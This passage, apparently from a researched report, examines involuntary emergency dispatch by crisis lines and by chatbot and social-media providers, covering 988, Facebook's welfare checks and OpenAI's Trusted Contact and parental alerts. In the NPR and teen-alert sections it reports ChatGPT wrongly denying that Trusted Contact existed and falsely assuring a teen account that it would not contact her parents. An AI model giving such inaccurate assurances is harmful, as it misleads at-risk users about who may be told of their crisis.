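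Responders then have to find her. 988 counsellors can't see a caller's exact location, according to CBS News. They can give the 911 emergency service a phone number or an internet address, according to *Compiled Resources* (2022), a table of crisis lines' published policies. At one group of centres in Drapeau's data, responders could not locate the person in about one in seven dispatches.

The counsellor must try to confirm that help arrived, for example by staying on the line or calling the 911 centre. A supervisor reviews the case, ideally within 72 hours. 988's template for this review covers whether staff tried to obtain consent, exhausted the alternatives and explored whether the person had a psychiatric advance directive, a document written before a crisis that sets out someone's treatment wishes. It does not cover whether staff told the person that help was coming.

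Crisis Text Line follows similar steps, but its clinical supervisors make the decision rather than the volunteer in the conversation. Supervisors act only if they believe the texter will otherwise carry out a suicide plan, according to Crisis Text Line (2020). They then share the necessary information with 911. An ambulance, a fire crew, police with mental-health training or, in some places, a mobile crisis unit may come, according to the organization's website.

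### How often it happens

Drapeau compiled reports that 988 centres and their predecessors sent to Vibrant between 2019 and 2023. The table compares figures for two groups of centres with those from Crisis Text Line and an earlier study of high-risk calls.

| Contacts counted | Total | Any dispatch | Dispatch without consent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls to local centres (Drapeau) | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
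| Calls to national back-up centres (Drapeau) | 1,155,584 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Crisis Text Line conversations, as reported in 2020 | Not stated | 0.82% | Not stated separately |
| Imminent-risk calls at eight centres, 2012 (Gould and colleagues) | 491 | 43% | 24.6% |

The percentages in the last row are much higher because it includes only people whom counsellors considered to be at imminent risk. Drapeau's local centres also reported involuntary dispatches equal to about a quarter of their imminent-risk calls. He warns that centres recorded the two categories separately and perhaps inconsistently, so it is unclear how much they overlap.

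*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) describes these calls in the most detail. Over nine months in 2012, 132 counsellors completed a questionnaire after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. On 39% of the calls, they reduced the risk enough that emergency services were not needed. They sent emergency services on 213 calls, including 121 without the caller's collaboration.

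Counsellors recorded a suicide attempt in progress on 99 of the 491 calls, and help was sent without the caller's collaboration on 47 of them. The other 74 dispatches without collaboration were for callers with no recorded attempt in progress. Most decisions to send help without collaboration therefore rested at least partly on a prediction of what the caller would do next.

The outcome also depended on who answered the call. Volunteers intervened without collaboration on 43% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 24% for paid staff. Volunteers worked far fewer hours a week, and the researchers could not separate the effect of volunteer status from that of less regular practice. Drapeau cites a larger difference between centres in 2007, before the network had a common policy on imminent risk. One centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Any differences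 between their callers probably don't explain the whole gap.

Crisis Text Line reported in *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) that about 3% of its conversations involved imminent risk, and that it de-escalated 69% of those and requested emergency services for the rest. That works out at about 0.9% of all conversations, close to the charity's 2020 figure.

### What people know before they call

Drapeau cites an April 2023 Pew and Ipsos poll of 5,052 American adults, in which 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% feared being forced to go to hospital. Many people have therefore heard or guessed that this can happen, but may not know how likely it is.

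Other callers don't know this can happen. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, has published the journalist Rob Wipond's investigations of call tracing. It describes a woman named Truong who called 988 while walking late at night. She says she was not actively suicidal and wanted to talk about her feelings anonymously. She did not know that counsellors might have her call traced and send police, and her local centre's website did not disclose it.

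988 Lifeline now tells users on its confidentiality page, updated in August 2026, that "confidential" does not mean "anonymous" and that it may share personal information if there is an imminent risk of harm. That distinction is useful, but the page doesn't mention that police may come to the user's door as a result. 988 Lifeline also tells users they have a right to ask the counsellor not to share their information. Readers could easily think this lets them refuse a dispatch, but the safety policy requires one regardless of consent.

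In a separate answer about police, 988 Lifeline states that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. Drapeau's data support the second claim only if cases where responders could not find the person are excluded. Across both groups of centres, 46% of all dispatches were voluntary and 41% were involuntary. Excluding the remaining cases raises the voluntary share to 53%. 988 Lifeline may be using newer data, but it should explain the calculation.

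The 2% figure can also mislead the people who most need it. It covers all callers, including those with no thoughts of suicide, so it understates the risk for a caller who tells the counsellor that she intends to die tonight. One in four is a better estimate of the chance that help will be sent to her without her agreement, so the answer should include both numbers.

Crisis services differ in how clearly they give this warning. Missouri 988's *Crisis Services Policy* warns plainly that the service may notify emergency services or law enforcement, but places the warning among its rules of use. Crisis Text Line's plain-language summary mentions sharing details to prevent death or serious injury, but texters must infer that this may lead to a visit from emergency responders.

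### Whether it does more good than harm

In *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024), 988 defends rescuing people without their consent. It argues that people are usually ambivalent about dying until the danger has passed or they have died, and that calling a suicide-prevention service suggests this ambivalence. Severe distress can also stop someone from seeing alternatives, and psychosis, drugs or alcohol may further impair their decision, so a refusal during a crisis may not reflect what the person would want a week later.

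Crisis lines have also sometimes done too little. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to crisis calls, including 33 with a suicide attempt in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in only six of those 33. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor took no rescue action. Findings like these led the network to write its first policy on imminent risk. In a later study by Gould and colleagues, 77% of calls with an attempt in progress led to a dispatch.

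The argument from ambivalence is plausible, but a caller's ambivalence isn't consent. Counsellors in the 2012 study saw substantial ambivalence about dying on only a third of imminent-risk calls, and little or none on 45%, though they may have missed some in a short conversation. Still, someone who doesn't know that 988 can send police hasn't accepted that risk by calling.

988 is unusually frank about the possible harm. It requires counsellors' training to cover discrimination, particularly against people of colour, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, and to explain that police are armed and that their encounters with people in distress can end in injury or death. An involuntary visit can traumatise callers and deter them from seeking help again. It can also reveal a young person's sexuality to their family or expose someone to a violent partner. Callers may then face ambulance and hospital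 bills, which are a particular burden if money troubles contributed to the crisis.

Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for transgender people, calls for an end to non-consensual interventions in *The Problem With 988* (2024), which combines help-seekers' experiences with existing research and policy documents. The group's definition of informed consent requires full disclosure of the risks and a way to opt out at any time without coercion. By that standard, involuntary dispatch would still be unacceptable if 988 clearly warned people about it, although the warning would make the service more honest.

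Testimony from people harmed by an intervention is good evidence that these harms occur, but it can't establish how often, because people with bad experiences have more reason to come forward. Stories from grateful survivors have the same limitation as evidence of benefit, and they should carry no less weight.

Suicide rates are high in the weeks after people leave psychiatric hospital, so getting someone to hospital alive doesn't end the danger. This makes it hard to count every completed dispatch as a life saved. The high rates alone don't show that admission made things worse, since hospitals admit many of these patients because they are already at high risk.

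Crisis lines do not yet know whether sending help without consent reduces deaths. Gould and colleagues could not ask people in acute danger to join a follow-up study, so they did not learn what happened to the callers or whether counsellors had judged them correctly. The forms that Drapeau analysed record whether a dispatch was voluntary, but not who responded. As of February 2024, neither Vibrant nor the federal agency that funds 988 had released data on involuntary commitment after contact with the line, according to CLASP (2024), an anti-poverty policy group.

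Research on crisis conversations is further along than research on dispatches. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of earlier studies, found that all nine studies of telephone lines reported less suicidal distress after a call. However, *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* notes that effects are generally small and that good evidence is sparse because researchers can't ethically withhold help from a control group. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, have since evaluated call outcomes for suicidal callers. To isolate the effect of a dispatch, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not receive one.

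The differences between centres might make that possible without denying anyone help. If similar callers reach centres that send emergency help at very different rates, researchers could use records with the names removed to compare later deaths and hospital admissions. They would need better data than Drapeau had, and the centres would first need to share a definition of imminent risk.

### Facebook's automated welfare checks

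Facebook began using software in this process on a large scale in 2017. Its system scanned posts and live videos for signs of suicide risk, including worried comments from friends, and passed the most concerning cases to human reviewers. The reviewers could send the user suggestions for support or ask local emergency services to make a wellness check, a visit to see whether the person was safe. Facebook reported more than 100 such checks in one month that year. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people over the previous year.

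Users could not opt out of Facebook's system, which did not run in the European Union. Sending help this way is harder to justify than a dispatch by a crisis line, because a 988 caller has contacted a service meant to prevent suicide, while a Facebook user may only have told friends about a terrible week. Facebook's reviewers also did not have to spend half an hour trying to agree on a safety plan with the user before calling for help.

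Ian Barnett and John Torous criticised the programme in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019. They argued that Facebook was doing something close to medical screening and research without the transparency and consent that medicine requires, and that outsiders could not judge whether it worked. Zuckerberg's figure illustrates the problem because it measures how many people responders reached, but not how many were in danger, objected, or were worse off afterwards.

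Facebook announced the system publicly, but an announcement that a company uses AI to save lives won't necessarily make a user realise that her own post could bring the police.

### What chatbot providers do now

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police. It does not appear to have reversed that position, apart from the exception Altman announced for some suicidal users under 18. Its April 2026 referral criteria concern risks to others. Anthropic's banner and Google's hotline card leave it to the user to contact help.

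OpenAI described this only as its current practice. It could change the practice, and it has not promised to warn users first. OpenAI would need to tell Nora in the app before any change took effect, because she may already have confided in ChatGPT on the understanding that it would not call the police.

There are good reasons not to copy Facebook. In the earlier example of a chatbot with one million weekly users, reviewers confirmed about 1,315 flags a week, roughly 100 of them wrongly. Even a correct flag indicates only a crisis signal, which is a broader category than imminent risk. At Crisis Text Line, about 20% of conversations involve suicidal thoughts and 3% involve imminent risk. If the same ratio applied here, about 180 of the 1,315 people would be in immediate danger, and sending police to all of them would mean more than 1,100 unnecessary visits a week. Chatbot users may differ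 from texters, but the ratio would have to be very different to make automatic dispatch sensible.

Some users fear a police visit that won't happen, while others may be waiting for one. The notice should correct both beliefs.

OpenAI has broadened its policy on threats to other people since August 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that Altman publicly apologised because the company had not alerted police to alarming chats connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in early 2026. OpenAI's April criteria then made clear that staff could treat a threat as credible even without a detailed plan.

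An AI company's referral can reach authorities in another country, as a later case in Brazil showed. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) recounts press reports about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

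In October, OpenAI linked to a report of the case as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots. The case did not change the published criteria, but it showed users two things missing from them. A chat in one country can reach police there through an American agency, and the police may not see the whole exchange. A notice that OpenAI "may contact law enforcement" also leaves out both points. If the lawyer is right, the second matters a great deal, because a message can read very differently without the reply that prompted it.

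The line between the two policies is also less clear to a user than to the company. If Nora writes that she wants to die and, two messages later, that her flatmate deserves to be hurt, OpenAI may treat the conversation as a threat to someone else. If OpenAI had told her only that it doesn't report self-harm, it would have given her false assurance.

### Warning people in advance

The main objection to an early warning is that it may lead to more deaths. Someone who knows that police might come may not call, or may call but hide from the counsellor how close she is to acting. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* lists fear of involuntary hospitalisation among the barriers that keep suicidal people from seeking help, and a warning could strengthen that fear.

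But the Pew poll shows that saying little has not made the fear go away. Some of the 41% who worried about law enforcement might be reassured to learn that the local centres sent help without the caller's consent on only about one call in 120. Others would still stay away, some with good reason, such as a violent partner at home or a previous encounter with armed police. A surprise visit is most dangerous for these people.

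Nobody has shown how many people a clear warning deters from seeking help or how many an involuntary dispatch rescues, so we don't know whether withholding the warning saves lives. That is too little evidence to justify keeping people ignorant of something this serious. Crisis lines should therefore warn people before they disclose anything, and so should any chatbot provider that begins sending help. The warning has to tell people that police may come even if they refuse, not just that "we may share information to keep you safe."

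The warning does not have to delay help. A text line could include it as one sentence in the first automatic reply, and a phone line could play it while the caller waits. Centres could introduce it at different times and compare how many people hang up, how many disclose suicidal thoughts and how many dispatches follow. If the warning deterred many people in danger, that would be a reason to improve the wording or restrict the practice.

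Chatbot providers that only show a helpline number still have a smaller duty to warn users, because they choose which services to recommend and those services have different rules. According to *Compiled Resources*, the LGBT National Hotline promised in August 2022 not to call police or rescue services for a caller, except over a credible threat to someone else. A provider could add a link beside each number, labelled "Will they send someone without asking me?", and keep the answers up to date. Nora could then choose a line she is willing to use instead of closing the banner because she fears all of them.

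### Telling someone that help is on its way

Even if Nora was warned before the conversation that help might be sent, she also has an interest in knowing when a supervisor has called 911. She could unlock the door, wake her flatmate, move away from anything the police might mistake for a threat, or explain that the counsellor has misunderstood. Now that a visit is certain, she might also decide to cooperate or propose a safer alternative. If she finds out only when armed officers knock at the door, she loses all of these options, and the encounter may be more dangerous.

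The case against telling her about a dispatch is stronger than the case against warning her in advance that one is possible. She could leave before anyone arrives, turn off her phone so that 911 can't find her, or act sooner than she had intended. A counsellor who believes she has only minutes may reasonably keep her talking without telling her. No study discussed here compares outcomes for people who know about a dispatch and people who don't, so the counsellor has to rely on judgement.

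Under 988's policy, staff should try to obtain consent before sending help, so many callers will at least hear that a dispatch is possible. But the policy does not require staff to tell someone who has refused an ambulance that one is coming.

Some services have made a firmer promise to tell callers before contacting emergency services. *Compiled Resources* quotes two lines that had this policy as of August 2022, Foundation 2 Crisis Services in Iowa and the California Peer-Run Warm Line. Foundation 2 also limited rescue to people who were actively harming themselves. These policies show that at least some services consider telling callers workable, but they don't prove that it is safe. Callers to a warm line, which offers support before a crisis becomes acute, may also be at lower risk than callers to 988.

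A sensible rule would be to tell the person unless there is a specific reason to think that telling her would put her or someone else in immediate danger. The supervisor should record that reason, and 988 could add it to its existing review form. The possibility that she might be upset would not qualify, since almost anyone would be. If Nora asks directly whether somebody is coming, the counsellor may decline to answer in an exceptional case but should not lie to her, because she may need to trust a crisis line again.

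If a service doesn't tell a user that help is coming, it should contact her afterwards to explain who made the decision, what information it shared and how she can complain. Not telling her is also much easier to defend if the service clearly warned her at the start that a visit was possible.

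## Setting up alerts to a trusted contact

A crisis line that sends help against someone's wishes has usually asked for their consent during the crisis, when they were least able to consider it. A provider could ask users before a crisis whom they would want to be told about one. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched on 7 May 2026, lets adult users name one other adult, whom OpenAI may later ask to check on them.

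In August 2025, OpenAI suggested two possible features: a button for messaging a saved contact with suggested wording, and an opt-in service through which ChatGPT would contact someone on the user's behalf. It announced the second in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a February post that also discussed lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health that a California court had just combined. The lawsuits may have sped up the feature, but the post doesn't establish that.

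### From the invitation to the alert

Suppose Nora had named her sister as her trusted contact a month before the night she wrote about not wanting to be alive. She would have opened the settings, entered her sister's name, email address and, if she wished, phone number, and ticked a consent box. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to talk to the person first and suggests wording, including a sentence about what kind of check-in would suit them. At this stage Nora could have stopped the process by closing the page. The feature works only on personal accounts, so an employee who confides in ChatGPT through a work account can't rely on it.

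Her sister then has a week to accept, and doesn't need a ChatGPT account. Alerts aren't active until she accepts. If she declines or doesn't answer, Nora learns only that her sister can't take part, which spares them both an awkward conversation. But if her sister actively declines, Nora can't invite her again, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. That seems harsh if her sister says no during a busy week and later regrets it.

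Correcting a contact's details is also risky. To change her sister's phone number, Nora has to remove her sister and send a new invitation, so she has no contact until her sister accepts. Users may therefore switch the feature off for several days while thinking they have made it more reliable.

When Nora writes her message at two in the morning, the software assesses it without her noticing. She agreed to this a month ago and can now avoid it only by not writing. She may also be unsure what would trigger an alert. OpenAI referred to self-harm in its launch announcement but now refers to suicide on its main help page. Someone who injures herself without wanting to die can't tell from these two descriptions whether her contact would be alerted.

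If the software finds a serious concern, ChatGPT warns Nora that it may alert her sister. It encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. This is the best part of the design, because Nora can still tell her sister in her own words. But OpenAI doesn't say whether doing so ends the review. It also doesn't promise to tell Nora afterwards whether the alert was sent, so she could be left wondering what her sister knows.

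Human review comes next, and OpenAI says it tries to finish this in under one hour. It has not published how often it succeeds or specified whether the hour starts with Nora's message, the flag or the warning.

If the reviewers agree with the software's flag, Nora's sister gets an email, a text, a WhatsApp message or a notification in the app. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the opening message says only that the user "may be going through a difficult time". Her sister has to open the details to learn that Nora discussed suicide. She never receives the transcript, so the quarrel with the flatmate stays private, but she also can't tell whether Nora wrote one despairing sentence or described a plan for that night.

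OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises Nora's sister to check in calmly, ask directly about suicide and avoid making Nora feel guilty. If she can't reach Nora, she should try another way and consider asking someone else Nora trusts. If she believes Nora may be in immediate danger, she should call the emergency services. Suppose Nora has fallen asleep with her phone off. Her sister knows only that trained reviewers are seriously worried and that Nora isn't answering, so she might reasonably call for an ambulance or the police. An alert can therefore lead to a non-consensual rescue even though OpenAI contacts only her sister. Nora should hear about this possibility before she names a trusted contact.

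### Changing one's mind during a crisis

Nora may see the warning and decide that she doesn't want her sister to know. OpenAI says users can always remove a contact, and the steps are short. But it doesn't explain in the launch announcement or the help pages whether removal cancels an alert that reviewers are already considering. Removal would probably stop the alert if the software looks up the contact only after a reviewer approves it, but the alert might still go out if the software saves the sister's details when it raises the flag. OpenAI could settle this with one sentence, ideally in the warning itself.

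If Nora removes her sister as her trusted contact, her sister also receives a short notice, which doesn't give a reason. A notice at ten past two in the morning might worry her enough to call, or she might think Nora is angry with her and leave her alone. If her sister wants to give up the role herself, her request goes through OpenAI's support staff and can take up to a week, so an alert could reach her days after she asked to leave.

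Psychiatric advance directives, in which people record their treatment wishes before a crisis, raise the same question of whether an earlier or a later wish should count. Laws differ on whether someone can revoke a directive during a crisis. Some people want to give up that option in advance, through what ethicists call a Ulysses contract. Defenders of these contracts argue that the illness makes the person refuse treatment. Critics reply that people also change their minds for good reasons they did not foresee when they signed.

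A hospital clinician can at least meet the patient and assess whether she is able to make the decision, while OpenAI's reviewers only read text. They may conclude that Nora is in danger, but they have little basis for deciding that her wish to remove her sister isn't really hers. This is a good reason to respect a cancellation, unless she has asked OpenAI in advance to ignore it.

A directive can also contain far more detail, such as which hospital frightened someone, what calms her and who should not be told. Trusted Contact stores one person's details and a ticked box. If Nora wants her sister to phone her before calling anyone else, she has to arrange that with her sister, and OpenAI's suggested sentences help a little with that.

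### Whether users know the feature exists

Consent given in advance works only if people hear about the choice before they need it. In September 2026, four months after the launch, NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee found that neither she, her editor, nor several other ChatGPT users they asked had ever received a notice about Trusted Contact. Megan Lim, a producer who had never used ChatGPT, then opened a new account on her phone. The app took her through registration and asked her to choose a voice, but didn't mention the feature.

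Lim asked the voice assistant about the feature. It replied that it saw no such feature for that situation and suggested, "Maybe you're thinking of another app". When Chatterjee insisted that the feature belonged to ChatGPT, the assistant corrected itself and explained that users had to set it up in advance.

NPR tested only one new account, so its test can't show how many users OpenAI has told. OpenAI could easily have shown that NPR's experience was unusual by publishing how many people have named a contact, but its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said only that the company had seen "good adoption".

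Raila also told NPR that Trusted Contact isn't available in ChatGPT's voice mode, though the company is working on it. She may have meant that users can't set it up by voice, or that a spoken conversation can't trigger an alert. The second would be much more serious, because someone who has named a contact and talks aloud about suicide would expect an alert that wouldn't be sent. On its help page, OpenAI lists the work and education accounts that lack the feature but doesn't mention voice.

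Raila said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user in serious distress writes about suicidal thoughts. This could help in a later crisis but is unlikely to help in the current one. If Nora named her sister at two in the morning, the feature would stay off until her sister woke up and accepted the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Raila said OpenAI was still adjusting when and how ChatGPT offers it, with advice from psychologists and researchers. She also pointed to other safeguards, such as crisis hotlines and reminders to take a break.

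### Who is likely to use it

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside has some evidence that people at risk want this kind of feature. She runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit whose peer-support groups include survivors of suicide attempts. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members said they would like to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. They had already joined a group to talk about suicide, so they are probably more willing than most to let others know they are at risk. Whiteside tried the set-up herself and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset.

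Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who have never told anyone they are suicidal to name a trusted contact. Many seriously suicidal people believe they are a burden, and to them, naming a contact means burdening that person. A clinician can work through this with a patient and help her choose a suitable person, which a settings page can't do. Lockman still welcomed another route to human support, but wanted research on its effects before believing that it saves lives.

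NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes someone the feature might have missed for this reason. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry, but hid the depth of her distress from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist. She died by suicide in February 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. Several people would have wanted an alert, but she would have had to choose one of them as her contact beforehand, when she felt better, and she was trying to protect them from knowing how distressed she was.

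### How an alert can go wrong

A trusted contact may be dangerous. Nora might name a partner who later becomes violent, or a controlling partner might set up the feature on her phone and name himself. An alert would tell him that she has discussed suicide, which he could use to frighten her or to discredit her in a dispute over children. If she removes him, he receives a notice, perhaps just as she is preparing to leave. *AI's Next Safety Test*, an article published by the Australian think tank Per Capita before the launch, warned that recent safety work did little for people endangered by those around them, including users living under coercive control. OpenAI advises users to choose someone they trust, but that trust can change later. Users should be able to remove a contact without the contact being notified, and the app could occasionally remind them to review their choice.

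The alert may also come too late. If reviewers finish at three and Nora's sister wakes at seven, the total delay is five hours, most of it outside OpenAI's control. Even the one-hour target may be hard to keep if many people enroll. Suppose 1% of the roughly 1.2 million people who show a crisis signal on ChatGPT each week had a trusted contact, and reviewers read one conversation from each. That would mean 12,000 reviews a week, or about 71 an hour. At ten minutes each, OpenAI would need 12 reviewers working at all times, or about 120 if 10% had a trusted contact. OpenAI probably sends fewer cases to review, but promoting the feature without hiring more reviewers would lengthen the wait.

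Trusted Contact will miss some crises, and no public test has measured how often. The closest evidence comes from tests of parental alerts on teenagers' accounts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour and triggered only a handful of alerts, according to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI says much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active.

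A false alarm to a trusted contact does less damage than a needless police visit, but it is hard to undo. OpenAI tells the contact that an alert may not reflect what the person is feeling, but it describes no way to send a correction. If Nora had been writing a short story, she would have to convince her sister herself, and her sister might expect a suicidal person to deny it too.

Finally, Nora may stop confiding in the chatbot. After one unwanted alert, she could remove her sister as her trusted contact, choose milder words or move to a chatbot that alerts nobody. The warning alone might have the same effect. But some users may speak more freely because they know someone will check on them. OpenAI could compare what enrolled users disclose before and after a warning, but it has published no such figures.

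### Choices for a designer

Other providers that want to offer such alerts have few examples to follow. Anthropic's crisis protocol and Google's account of its hotline card describe no such alerts for adults, although a smaller companion or wellness app may offer them.

Asking every user once, outside a crisis, whether they want to name a trusted contact seems better than waiting for them to find the setting, provided that "not now" is as easy to choose as "yes". Pressure to name someone would lead to careless choices, and some people have nobody safe to name. The tool can ask again during a crisis, as long as it makes clear that it won't alert the contact that night.

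OpenAI allows one contact per account, which limits how many people learn about a crisis but makes the alert depend on one person seeing it. If each contact had a 40% chance of seeing a message within an hour at night, and they slept and woke independently, having three contacts would raise the chance that at least one saw it to 78%. But a false alarm would also reach all three. The provider could make this less likely by alerting contacts in an order the user has chosen, and moving to the second only if the first doesn't confirm within, say, 15 minutes. Contacts would need a button to confirm, which OpenAI's instructions to them don't mention.

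The hardest choice is whether the user can cancel an alert. A cancel button would let a novelist stop a false alarm set off by her fiction and let someone with an abusive partner protect herself, but a person determined to die could use it too. The designer could let each user decide in advance by asking on the set-up page, "If you cancel an alert during a crisis, should we still send it?" Some people would say yes because they know they push others away when they are at their worst. If the user leaves the question blank, cancelling should stop the alert, and ChatGPT should show the helpline again.

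## Alerting parents while being open with the teenager

Trusted Contact is for adults. A 15-year-old on ChatGPT can't choose an older cousin or a favourite teacher as her contact, because OpenAI sends alerts about teenagers to the parent or guardian linked to the account. She can refuse the link or end it later, but that may be hard to do at home. She has less choice than Nora about who learns of a crisis, and OpenAI promises her less warning.

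### From linking to the alert

OpenAI introduced parental alerts on 29 September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. The parent and teenager both have to opt in (Fortune, 2026), and either can send the invitation. A parent can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one adult.

Once the accounts are linked, alerts are on by default. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team of trained people then reviews the case and contacts the parent if there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some alerts would be false alarms, but said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

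Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on youth and families, says in Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted, and that the company aims to alert the parent within an hour of the prompt. OpenAI's public description of Trusted Contact is less specific about both the review and the timing.

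The parent gets an email, a text or a notification on their phone. The alert describes the type of concern and may link to sources of help. It doesn't include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply a transcript.

OpenAI has since added other reasons for an alert. The table is based on OpenAI's page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* as it stood at the end of November 2026.

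| Reason for the alert | Introduced | Do trained reviewers check it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious concern about self-harm | September 2025 | Yes |
| Account permanently closed over violence | July 2026 | The process "may differ" |
| Possible disordered eating | September 2026 | Yes |
| Chat ended, or account suspended, over violence | Rolling out gradually | The process may differ from the one for self-harm |

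Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported that OpenAI was adding alerts about closed accounts. OpenAI said at the time that it did not intend them for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. The newest alerts could be harder to keep within those limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, says ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the chat shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI should say whether a person checks each case before a parent is alerted, because otherwise a software error could lead it to tell a parent that their child seems dangerous.

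In August 2026 the company also launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the alerts about eating disorders, which started on 10 September. Teenagers get the new protections automatically, but nobody gets alerts about them unless they have linked their account to a parent's.

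### What the teenager is told

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* told teenagers, below the steps for inviting a parent, that linking lets the parent receive safety notifications in limited situations but not read their conversations. By the end of November, those steps no longer included the sentence about notifications and covered only which settings the teenager could see and which she couldn't change. The top of the page still mentions the alerts, and the invitation itself may too, but OpenAI has moved a clear warning away from the steps where teenagers need it.

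New teenage users also see five introductory screens. On the one about well-being, they read that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics and may suggest a break. That screen would be a natural place to mention that staff may read a conversation about self-harm and text a parent.

It is less clear whether OpenAI tells the teenager when it sends an alert. With Trusted Contact, ChatGPT warns Nora that it may notify her sister. OpenAI doesn't promise a similar warning on its help page for parents and teenagers, so a girl might first learn of the alert when her mother walks into her room. OpenAI may warn teenagers in practice, but they can't rely on it to do so.

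The chatbot can also give a false assurance. In a test on 17 September 2026, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact her parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. The model that writes the replies may have no information about the separate alert system, but a teenager has no reason to know there are two systems.

If a teenager unlinks her account, the alerts stop, but OpenAI tells her parent that she has unlinked it. This protects a teenager who unlinks to hide a crisis, but it exposes one who unlinks because she is afraid of her parent. She should know this before she accepts the invitation.

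### When OpenAI can't reach a parent

OpenAI's position on calling the authorities changed quickly in September 2025. Early that month it still said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Two weeks later Altman promised that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal under-18 was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. OpenAI was more cautious in its launch post for parental controls. It wrote that it was still working out when and how to contact the police or other emergency services, for example when there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent.

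Some press reports did not distinguish finished features from unfinished ones. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that the update let both parents and law enforcement receive notifications, although OpenAI had described notifying law enforcement as unfinished work.

A year later, the help page advises parents to call emergency services if a teenager may be in immediate danger, but doesn't say whether OpenAI would ever call them itself. It also doesn't explain what counts as failing to reach someone. A text message can be sent to a phone that is switched off, and the page doesn't mention a button for parents to confirm they have read it. Families need to know how long OpenAI waits for an answer, whether it tries anyone else, and what it could tell an ambulance crew about the teenager's location.

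### What Common Sense Media found

In an assessment published on 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its Youth AI Safety Institute had sent the product more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after.

To test the alerts, the researchers opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and no earlier chats, and linked each one to a parent's account before starting. They wrote as four invented teenagers: one was suicidal, one injured herself, one restricted her food and one made herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements about the problem. No parent account received an alert.

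The institute also ran its standard mental-health prompts on accounts it used for weeks, and it did receive alerts for those accounts. The figures come from the full report, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

| Test | Prompts or length | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---:|---|
| More than a dozen new linked accounts | Under 5 minutes to 1 hour each | 0 | None arrived |
| One linked account, before the August launch | 990 prompts over several weeks | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
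| One linked account, after the launch | 450 prompts | 2 | Within an hour |

Press reports disagree about the alerts. There were four in total, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) counted only the alerts in the last row. The L.A. Times implied that "a handful" of alerts came from the new accounts, which produced none.

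Dividing four alerts by 1,440 prompts would make the system look worse than the test can show, because a parent needs one timely alert about a crisis, not one for each of the 792 prompts that psychiatrists judged to call for a crisis resource. The delays are more informative, since a parent who hears about suicidal messages three days later has lost the chance to help that night. LiFO's *ChatGPT*, a Greek account of an earlier test, reports that a father who tried the controls in the week they launched also got his alert late, after 24 hours.

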